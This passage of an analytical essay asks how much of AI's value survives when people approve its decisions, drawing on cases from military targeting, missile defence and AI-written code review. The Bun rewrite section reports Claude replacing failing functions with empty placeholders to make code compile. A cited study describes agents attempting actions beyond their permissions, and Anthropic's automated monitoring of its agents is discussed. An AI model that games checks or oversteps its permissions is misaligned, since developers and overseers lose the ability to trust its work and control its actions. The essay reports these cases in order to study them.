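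The same forecaster notes that the best human forecasters already use AI for research. The Cup therefore probably compared AI alone with people advised by AI, with few unaided people as a baseline. If AI alone does as well as advised experts, an expert's approval adds little accuracy on questions like these.

Checking the AI's forecasts does add time. He estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Suppose an unaided analyst produces one forecast a week, an analyst who spends two hours checking each AI forecast produces 20, and one copy of the AI working office hours produces 80. If every forecast is worth the same, the advisory share is 19/79, or 0.24. How much checking reduces the share depends on how many forecasts people can use. A minister who has time to read only 20 gains nothing from the other 60, and the share is then 1.

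### What forecasting questions leave out

Tournament questions are about events that everyone can see and agree on afterwards. An intelligence agency also wants to know what another government is hiding, and some of that is never revealed. Its analysts may have a report from an informant that no public AI has seen. The report stops being private to the analysts once the agency puts it and an AI on the same secure network.

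Ministers also ask what would happen if they took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts told the essay's author that AI was improving but probably still behind the best superforecasters.

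Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose tankers are attacked 40% of the time when a navy sends an aircraft carrier to a region, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Navies send carriers when they already expect trouble, so a minister who concluded from these figures that carriers provoke attacks could be wrong. Without the carrier, the rate might have been 60% instead of 40%. The minister needs to know the effect of sending a carrier, and a tournament that scores only what happened can't directly test that.

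Somebody also has to think of the question. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says the most advanced systems can now write their own questions about the future. Mantic has worked for the British government, so some governments are evidently interested, but Shevlane is describing the kind of product his company sells.

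### From detection to approval

Military targeting begins with the same kind of analysis and ends with an order to fire. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military, covers the whole sequence. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes more recent versions. The table combines the two accounts.

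| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find and identify | Combines sensor data and marks possible targets on images | Check the labels |
| Select and prioritise | Displays the evidence and passes requests up the chain of command | Decide which targets are lawful and worth attacking, and approve them |
| Assign a weapon | Ranks aircraft or guns by time, distance and fuel | Choose one and order the strike |
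| Assess the damage | Collects images of the result | Judge whether the strike worked |

Software speeds up every row, but in the process as described a person makes each decision to attack. This is advisory use.

Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the American targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but Probasco is its only source. She interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the system, but she doesn't say which of them made each claim or define "performance". The corps was also firing at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war with much older computers. The hundredfold saving in staff is an insiders' estimate from an exercise, though even a tenfold saving would be a large gain for a system that only advises.

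Such a gain could come from automating data collection. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led the Maven project, as saying that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. If software did all the collecting and people analyzed each target for as long as before, they could handle about 33 times as many targets. Cukor's percentages are surely rough, but they show that software that only advises can provide most of the available speed without people spending less time analyzing each target.

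After that, only the remaining 3% is left, and people can do it faster only by examining each target less. According to Probasco, army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to fire. If a cell of 20 people made all of them, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each had to review every decision, they would have 24 seconds each.

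The software's accuracy matters a great deal at that speed. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time. If that still holds, people who do the job properly reject or correct four labels in ten, and removing those people would make the results much less accurate. Newer versions may be better, but the Pentagon has not published a comparison of Maven alone with the people who use it.

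### Maven in the war with Iran

The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. American forces attacked more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Maven, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, helped select the targets.

Officials say that AI only advised in the Iran campaign. A spokesman for Central Command, which ran the campaign, called the systems "tools" that assist human experts, according to Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people made the final decisions on what to attack, and that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, reports an air force general's similar claim that intelligence about threats now reaches the cockpit in two or three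 seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. That would be a large gain from advice alone, because the pilot still decides how to respond to the warning.

Independent evidence is scarce. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven, while Manson quotes Cooper saying the campaign was nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The two figures measure different things, and neither separates the effect of AI from that of more aircraft and missiles. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed. Nobody has published how long people spent on each target or how many they rejected, so outsiders can't tell how meaningful the human approval was.

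Counting targets is also a poor measure of value. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Almost nine months after those first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers, which an advisory share calculated from the number of targets would not reflect.

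### The school in Minab

On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials who took part in the investigation described a series of failures to reporters: outdated intelligence, too little time to finalise targets, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI.

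The targeting database listed the site as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes there and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the database. Other people reviewed the building several times in later years but did not update the entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

People therefore had the kind of private information that is supposed to justify keeping humans in charge, but it never reached those who approved the strike. A commander who sees only what the software displays has no information that the software lacks.

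Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since built tools to look for such inconsistencies. The staff and the company each seem to have thought the other was checking. If the officials' account is right, this was an unusual form of automation bias, because people trusted Maven to do something that Palantir says was never its responsibility.

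The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that no available reporting shows an AI deciding alone to attack the school. An older process using the same database could have led to the same mistake. Full delegation to an AI would also have led to it, unless the AI had compared the database entry with recent satellite images, which showed a playground and separate entrances.

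The hurry was at least partly a choice. Waiting for approval can mean losing a mobile missile launcher, which may drive away within minutes, but not a building. Hitting many sites before an enemy can react has some military value, but taking another day to check a fixed site on the edge of a compound would probably have sacrificed very little. Commanders could give fixed targets a long review and keep the fast procedure for those that move.

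### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While the military was using Claude in Iran, its maker, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over what else the military could do with it. Anthropic had accepted work on lethal operations, but its contract ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026, according to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded that the contract drop those limits and allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using it.

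Anthropic argues that AI models are not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responds that a private company should not be able to limit military action, and government lawyers have added that Anthropic's restrictions might disable systems during an operation (The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting*, 2026).

Anthropic and the Pentagon are arguing about largely different questions. Anthropic's argument is about how much delegation is worth once the AI's errors are counted, so it would weaken if models became more reliable. The Pentagon is arguing about who sets the limits, and its argument would hold even if it agreed that autonomous weapons were a bad idea today. The Pentagon's demand is therefore weak evidence that it expects to gain much by removing people from decisions to attack.

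The courts have divided over the penalty and have not settled whether the limits were wise. In August, a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's action "illegal and baseless". In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, reasoning that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse some tasks (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, 2026). The Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

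The military kept using Claude for months after the quarrel began. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that Claude was still supporting the bombing campaign in late March. The Pentagon evidently found the AI worth having as an adviser, even with the limits on its use.

A ban on fully autonomous weapons requires a person to approve each attack, but it doesn't necessarily require that person to examine anything.

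### Twenty seconds a target

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, a system that Israel's army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Their account came from several sources in Israeli intelligence, according to Fortune (2024). According to the passage quoted in Longreads (2024), the system marked tens of thousands of people, and early in the war officers had general approval to adopt its lists without having to check its reasons or the raw intelligence. One source called his role a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, making sure it was a man, before authorising a bombing.

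The army rejects this account. It says analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law, according to The Conversation. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two sides, reports that the army also rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools serve a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army can have a rule for analysts that some officers don't follow. But the sources are anonymous, and one officer's 20 seconds may not be typical. Another analyst might also have examined a file before it reached him. Records of how long reviewers spent and how often they said no would settle much of this, but the army has not published any.

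If the 20-second account is accurate, one officer could approve 180 targets in an hour, while an officer who spent 20 minutes examining the evidence for each would get through three. This sixtyfold increase comes entirely from skipping the examination, so the approval is nominal and the gain comes from delegation rather than advice. Cukor described a different gain, in which software fetches the data and people think for as long as before.

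Checking that a target is a man stops one kind of mistake, but a simple program could do the same check. According to +972, the army knew that about 10% of the people Lavender marked were wrongly marked. At that rate, 180 approvals would include about 18 such people, and nearly all of the men among them would pass the check.

This kind of pressure was foreseeable. A 2021 book on human-machine teams described a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets as a problem. According to the +972 article reproduced in AllSides' *'Lavender'* (2024), the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit wrote the book. The fastest way for an army to ease that bottleneck, as for the bank with too many loan files, is to ask less of each reviewer.

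### Seconds of warning

Reviewers of a target list could take longer if their commanders let them, but the crew of a warship under missile attack often can't. Navies and armies therefore built weapons with automatic modes decades before modern AI. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. The Patriot air-defence system and the Navy's Aegis system also have automatic modes.

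The curve of the Earth sets the limit for a missile that flies just above the sea. A radar can see it from a distance, in kilometres, of roughly

4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. For a radar 20 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, that is about 28 km.

Suppose the ship has to destroy the missile at least 5 km away to avoid being hit by the wreckage. A missile travelling at 900 metres a second, more than twice the speed of sound, covers the 23 km before that point in about 26 seconds. If the radar takes 5 seconds to confirm the detection and the ship's interceptor takes nearly 6 to fly out, about 15 seconds remain for a decision. Against a missile travelling at 300 metres a second, the crew would have about 66 seconds.

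A trained officer can approve one shot in 15 seconds. If each approval takes him 10 seconds and eight missiles arrive together, he can approve only one before it is too late to stop the rest. If unaided people would stop none and the automatic mode would stop all eight, the advisory share is 1/8. The loss comes from delay and volume together, since the same 10 seconds would do no harm with a single missile.

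The operator could instead approve the whole group at once, or switch on the automatic mode when an attack seems likely. Both are bounded delegation, because the operator decides the conditions for shooting rather than each shot. US policy allows for this. It requires a special senior review for other autonomous weapons, but exempts supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against very fast or very large attacks.

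As in high-speed trading, most of AI's value comes from being allowed to act immediately, so a better model would do little to increase the share kept when AI advises and humans decide.

### Friendly aircraft

Software with the same authority can also kill its operators' own forces. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing three airmen.

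A person approved the first shot. According to the British accident inquiry, the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft's identification signal was not working. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. Their approval was a poor safeguard because they had little information besides the system's classification.

The second shot seems to have been automatic. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

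The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later noted that real missiles had been rare. Patriots engaged nine of them, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. A system that recognised every missile but mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would flag the nine missiles and about four friendly aircraft, so nearly a third of its targets would be friendly.

In a mass attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, the same error rate would hardly matter, and waiting for a person to decide could lose a base. The Board recommended giving Patriot operators more involvement and control, which barely weakens the defence when missiles come one at a time and the sky is full of friendly aircraft. A commander can often judge hours in advance which situation is more likely, and so has time to decide whether to turn on the automatic mode, even though no one has time to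 approve each shot.

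## Software written by AI agents and reviewed by people

Unlike a shot at an incoming missile, a change to a program can nearly always wait an hour for someone's approval. The difficulty is that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps such as finding, editing and running code, can now write code much faster than people can read it.

### From request to release

A change usually starts as a request, for example from a customer who wants to pay by bank transfer. A developer writes the code, and automated tests check that it works and that nothing else has broken. The developer then opens a pull request so that colleagues can review the change. If they approve, someone merges it into the main version of the program, and the company later ships that version to customers.

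If an AI agent writes the code and a person has to approve the pull request, this still counts as advisory use, even though the AI has done nearly all the work.

The slowest step limits the output of the whole process. Suppose a team can write 20 changes a week, review 30 and ship 50, so it ships 20. If AI agents let it write 100, it ships only 30, because its reviewers can't check any more than that. Writing five times as many changes raises output by half and leaves 70 more changes unreviewed every week. Faster agents would add to this backlog without raising output.

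If the team stopped reviewing, it would ship 50 changes a week. Advice adds 10 changes a week and delegation would add 30, so the advisory share is 0.33. This assumes that all 50 changes are worth making. If only 25 are, the team has time to review all of them, and the share is 1. A software company therefore loses value by keeping human review only when it has more worthwhile changes than its reviewers can check.

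### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company set its engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

By the end of the study period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI may not explain the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with their coworkers in the same months, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

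The company as a whole opened 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Its review process changed a great deal.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Commented on by a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and about a third of all pull requests had no human review. The company had delegated the decision on that third and had begun to approve some of them automatically after an AI review. Approvals without comment are harder to classify, because the reviewer may have read every line and found no fault. But the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many as before without comment, which looks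 like a drift towards nominal approval.

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. Reviewers commented on about 39 of the 100 and 65 of the 310. At the old rate of 39%, 65 commented reviews would cover 167 pull requests. If the company had kept to that rate, it would have kept only 67 of the 210 additional pull requests, an advisory share of about 0.32. This figure is rough because the calculation assumes that every pull request is equally valuable and that a comment proves careful reading, and because some developers were already using AI in early 2025.

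Relaxing the review standard did no visible harm. The share of pull requests merged stayed roughly flat, as did the share that reverted an earlier change. But a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality when review is more lenient, and neither measure would detect an outage or code that nobody can understand in three years. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

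Careful review also got slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received comments took more than about 63 hours from first code to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company reduced its overall delays by sending fewer changes through careful review.

Other organisations have instead limited how much code reaches reviewers. *the final bottleneck*, a developer's essay, describes how the open-source project Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. This keeps the review queue short, but it also discards good changes from strangers unread.

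Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Senior engineers may catch more mistakes, but limiting approval to them leaves fewer reviewers. If they do 12 of the 30 weekly reviews in the earlier example, and AI helps with every change, the team can ship only 12 changes a week, fewer than the 20 it shipped without AI. The rule is easier to justify for changes that could shut down a payment system than for minor ones, such as moving a button.

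### From more code to more software

Merging more changes doesn't necessarily give customers more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and review code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier.

Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. All three together had a much smaller effect on finished products.

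| Measure | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each step combines the output of the step before it with effort at the step itself, such as a person's time for review. If AI multiplies the earlier output by A and human effort stays the same, the next step's output grows by a factor of

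[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the step's output rises when the earlier output rises by 1%, for small changes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more code can make up for less human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next step's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

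The model fits the pattern, but this doesn't establish that review is the cause. The estimate of σ comes from how the effects shrink, and they would also shrink if developers had run out of features worth releasing.

Much of the drop in measured gains occurs before a colleague reviews any code. Lines of code rise 17-fold, but pull requests rise only 2.5-fold. This gap may partly reflect the time developers spend checking their own agents' work, as well as wordier code. Releases rise only 1.3-fold. Review could account for some of this further drop, but so could the way developers count releases, since a team that still ships once a month with twice as many improvements each time has produced more without making more releases.

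The best evidence of weak demand comes from software already released. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has broadly risen since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. A shortage of code reviewers can't explain low use of apps that people can already install. The apps may be poor, or people may be slow to discover them, but the data can't distinguish between the two.

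The makers of such apps probably lose little through human review, because the additional apps would have been worth little. A company with paying customers waiting for particular features could lose much more. The study leaves out software that firms build for businesses or for their own use, so it provides little evidence of how common that situation is.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

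Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer used a pre-release version of Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. The code moved from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

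Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. At least two other copies reviewed each piece of work. They saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to look for errors.

Sumner worked out the translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output, and when he saw a recurring fault, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He also read a lot of the code and merged it himself.

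But he couldn't have read all of it in that time. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 63 forty-hour weeks to read the million lines in the final pull request, so ordinary review would have used up much of the year he saved. He approved the result as a whole, while the AI decided on thousands of smaller changes without him, which is close to delegation within limits he set.

The new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. Sumner also lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped), which his team has fixed. Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, has run on the new Bun since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner's employer, Anthropic, owns Bun and sells Claude, so it benefits from his account, but the code is public and many people use it.

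### When tests can replace a reviewer

Sumner could merge a million lines because Bun already had a test suite that makes more than a million checks. A test records in advance what a program must do in a particular case. Once someone has decided that a 10% discount on a €50 order leaves €45, a computer can check that result in a fraction of a second after every change. People judge each rule once instead of after every change, so their judgment no longer limits how many changes they can accept.

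Translating a program from one language to another is an especially good case for this, because the old program already defined what the new one should do. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they ran unchanged on both versions.

The tests still missed the 19 regressions. In one, the Zig code performed a necessary step inside a check that always runs. The nearest Rust equivalent runs that check, and the step inside it, only in the developers' debugging version. That version worked, but a feature failed for some users of the released version.

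An AI can also pass a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He changed the reviewers' instructions to prevent such workarounds, and before merging the code he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

New features seldom have thorough tests, because nobody has yet settled exactly what they should do. If the AI writes both the code and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both. Suppose a company asks for a discount for customers "over 65" and means to include people who are exactly 65. The AI might exclude them and add a test confirming that they pay full price. The test would pass, and only someone who knew what the company meant could see the error. Tests also can't show whether the discount was a good idea.

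Some companies have dropped human review anyway. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study from November, reports that the software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Developers online disagree about this, and some criticise the quality of the code that companies have published without human review. The rule is reasonable where tests cover nearly everything that could go badly wrong, but elsewhere it leaves customers to find the faults that the tests miss.

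### AI companies' own agents

AI companies use agents more heavily than most companies, and Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI (*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, 2026). In September it announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026). Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

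Anthropic produced the 26% figure itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. The figure also measures how much of the work Claude does, not how much it decides. Work could fit the definition whether a supervisor reads every line or only glances at the result.

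Anthropic's monitoring figures show how much authority its agents have to act without human review. About 30,000 agents work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. In this monitoring, people review only exceptions, fewer than one case for every 4 million decisions.

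The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so these numbers don't measure how much of Claude's code people read. People evidently still read enough of it to slow Anthropic down, because The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic has also added an automated Claude reviewer for all proposed code changes, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* (2026).

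OpenAI's figures suggest that people do more than approve finished work. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The figure excludes failed tasks, and an intervention could range from a one-line hint to the rescue of a failing task.

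Suppose agents attempt 100 such tasks and succeed at 60, but 33 of those successes depend on a person's help. Alone, the agents would have finished only 27. At 20 minutes each, the 33 interventions take 11 hours of a person's time and more than double the number of finished tasks. A reviewer who sees the work only at the end could reject the 33 tasks that failed without help, but would have to send them back or redo them to get anything useful.

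## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Code reviewers often have days to make a decision, while the crew of a ship under missile attack may have 15 seconds. The table compares the main cases. Its last column gives the advisory share or the reason nobody can calculate it.

| Case | What people decide | Time available | Volume | More accurate alone | What people know that the AI doesn't | Advisory share |
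|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tasks | Each answer | No pressure | About 30 cases | AI, in two-thirds of comparisons | Very little | About 0.5 |
| Swedish mammograms | Whether to recall a woman | Days | About 50 an hour per reader | About equal | Symptoms she reports | Not measurable: no AI alone |
| Chest X-rays | The diagnosis | Minutes | Set by the experiment | AI | Clinical history | About 0 |
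| Written medical cases | The diagnosis | About 10 minutes | Up to six cases | AI | Nothing | 0.11 to 0.83 |
| Kenyan clinics | Diagnosis and treatment | 11 minutes | 9,691 patients | Unknown | How the patient looks and sounds | Not measurable: no AI alone |
| Insulin doses | Each change of dose | Days | Several changes a week per patient | Unknown | Little | Not measurable: no advised physicians |
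| American car loans | Whether to bid, and the terms | Until a rival wins the loan | 2 million applications | Program | Remarks by dealers | Not measurable: no advised underwriters |
| Chinese business loans | Final terms | Half-hour interview | 18,490 approved loans in a year | Unclear | Family support, odd cash flow | Not measurable: no comparable unaided officers |
| Car parts | Which parts each shop drops | Weeks | Thousands of parts | Software on old parts, perhaps not on new ones | News from suppliers | Not measurable: no unaided buyers |
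| Online fashion | Deeper discounts | About a week | 39,000 products per category | Unclear | Trends the forecasts miss | Not measurable: no unaided managers |
| Employee savings | Whether to restore the target mix | Days or weeks | Occasional alerts | AI | Their own plans | 0.99, partly simulated |
| Hedge funds | Which trades to make | Hours or days | Varies | Unclear | Varies | Not measurable: no funds with identical signals |
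| Trading races | Only the strategy and limits | 5 to 10 microseconds | 537 a day per large company | About equal, but people are too slow | Nothing | 0 |
| Political forecasts | The probability | Days | Up to 80 a week per copy of the AI, in an example | About equal | Secret reports | Not measurable: too few unaided forecasters |
| Targets in Iran | Whether to attack | Minutes to days | Over 1,000 on the first day | Probably people | Changes at a site | Not measurable: no published comparison |
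| Missile defence | Whether to fire | About 15 seconds | Eight missiles at once, in an example | Depends on the air traffic | Where friendly aircraft are | 0.13, in an example |
| Software changes | Whether to merge | Hours or days | 44 a month per developer | Unknown | What the company wanted | About 0.32 |

Ten of the seventeen cases have no advisory share, mostly because researchers tested only two of the three arrangements. Among the other seven, the shares for medicine measure accuracy, the one for savings measures money, and the one for software measures finished work, so small differences between them are not meaningful.

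### When advice keeps most of the value

The size of the AI's lead over people is a poor guide to the advisory share. The AI outperformed people on chest X-rays, written diagnoses and savings, but the advisory share in these cases ranges from about 0 to 0.99. Time, volume and how people use the advice explain more of the variation.

If a decision loses half its value every *h* hours and a person takes *t* hours to approve it, the fraction of the value that remains is 2^(−t/h). After a two-hour review, a decision whose value halves every two weeks keeps 99.6% of it, while one whose value halves every two hours keeps 50%. Savings plans are like the first decision, and decisions in trading races lose value far faster than the second.

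A high volume of decisions is less of a problem when people can review the ones that account for most of the value. Volume is therefore a bigger problem for software changes that are all equally useful than for loans, where most of the value may be in a few large ones.

When people have enough time for every case, the advisory share depends on what they do with the advice. GPT-4's share in medical diagnosis was much higher when physicians saw a comparison of the two opinions than when they had an ordinary chatbot. Advice seems to work best when it gives people something specific to check and draws on evidence they haven't already seen. Quick feedback probably helps too. Incentives also matter, though Zara's experience suggests that good ones aren't enough.

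Outside the laboratory, people mostly improved on the AI when someone, such as a supplier or a borrower, had given them information it didn't have.

One severe problem is enough to make the share of value kept low, and several moderate ones can have the same effect. If reviewers can cover half of the potential gain, delay leaves 90% of that, and bad overrides leave 80% of what remains, the share is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.36.

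### Gwern's premises

Gwern's case for AI agents rests partly on speed. Speed is decisive in trading races and missile defence, and it matters in software. In most of the other cases, human review takes little time compared with how long the decision keeps its value.

The premise that people eventually do more harm than good holds for only some of the decisions the same people make, as with the buyers of old and new car parts. It also seems wrong for targeting, if Maven's labels are still as unreliable as reported.

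Gwern also expects overseers to lose their skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The paper also cites evidence that people who rely on AI think less critically. But none of the studies in the table followed people's unaided skill for several years, so it is unknown how much skill loss affects the advisory share.

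The German bank's customers and some large investors in hedge funds evidently cared whether a person was involved, so the premise that people care only about outcomes is the weakest.

Organisations have moved both towards and away from letting AI decide. The Chinese lender gave decisions back to its officers, while the software company stopped reviewing a third of its pull requests. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human approval as the current default, and many expected to move to monitoring as they gained confidence in the AI. Their answers support Gwern on the direction of change and fit Karnofsky's expectation that autonomy would grow gradually.

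### Arrangements in between

People often make their best contributions in a small group of decisions, such as orders for new products or credit for firms with no public accounts. An organisation that can identify this group in advance can delegate the rest to AI.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 large loan applications a day, each worth 11 if the AI decides and 12 if an advised officer does, and 9,000 small ones worth 1 each whoever decides. With AI, its fifty officers can review 4,800 applications a day, starting with the large ones. Without AI, the officers would earn the bank 12,000 a day.

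| Arrangement | Value per day | Gain as a share of full delegation's gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Officers decide everything, with advice | 15,800 | 0.48 |
| AI decides everything | 20,000 | 1.00 |
| AI decides small loans, officers large ones | 21,000 | 1.13 |

The limit on loan size recovers the whole gap and a little more. It also gives officers up to 24 minutes for each large loan instead of 5. In practice, routing mammograms in Sweden cut the number of readings by 44%.

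If the AI alone approves loans under $10,000, the bank gives up whatever an officer would have noticed in them. People may also exploit the limit. A borrower who knows about it could ask for two loans of $7,500 instead of one for $15,000. American underwriters' loans bunched just below the threshold for a restriction on risky lending.

The losses are different under exception review. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) compares the reviewer to a switch rather than a gate, because she can redirect the process but it runs without her. An error that triggers no alarm never reaches her, and some harm may be done before she can intervene. Limiting override rights by type of case also prevents good overrides in the categories where overrides aren't allowed.

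People can also step back further, setting the objectives and reviewing only overall results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says this can handle any volume of decisions but reveals harm to individuals late. It recommends combining the levels, with a person approving individual decisions only when they exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. The organisation then has to specify which decisions those are. Anthropic is considering human approval for certain decisions as its agents do more AI research, but according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), it has not yet said which.

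Rules written in advance can let through more unwanted actions than case-by-case approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with AI agents that tried to do more than they should. Among the first 94 participants, the share of overreaching actions blocked was 25 percentage points lower for those who wrote rules than for those who approved actions individually (interval 10 to 40). Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Those who approved actions individually still allowed about 40% of the overreaching actions they saw.

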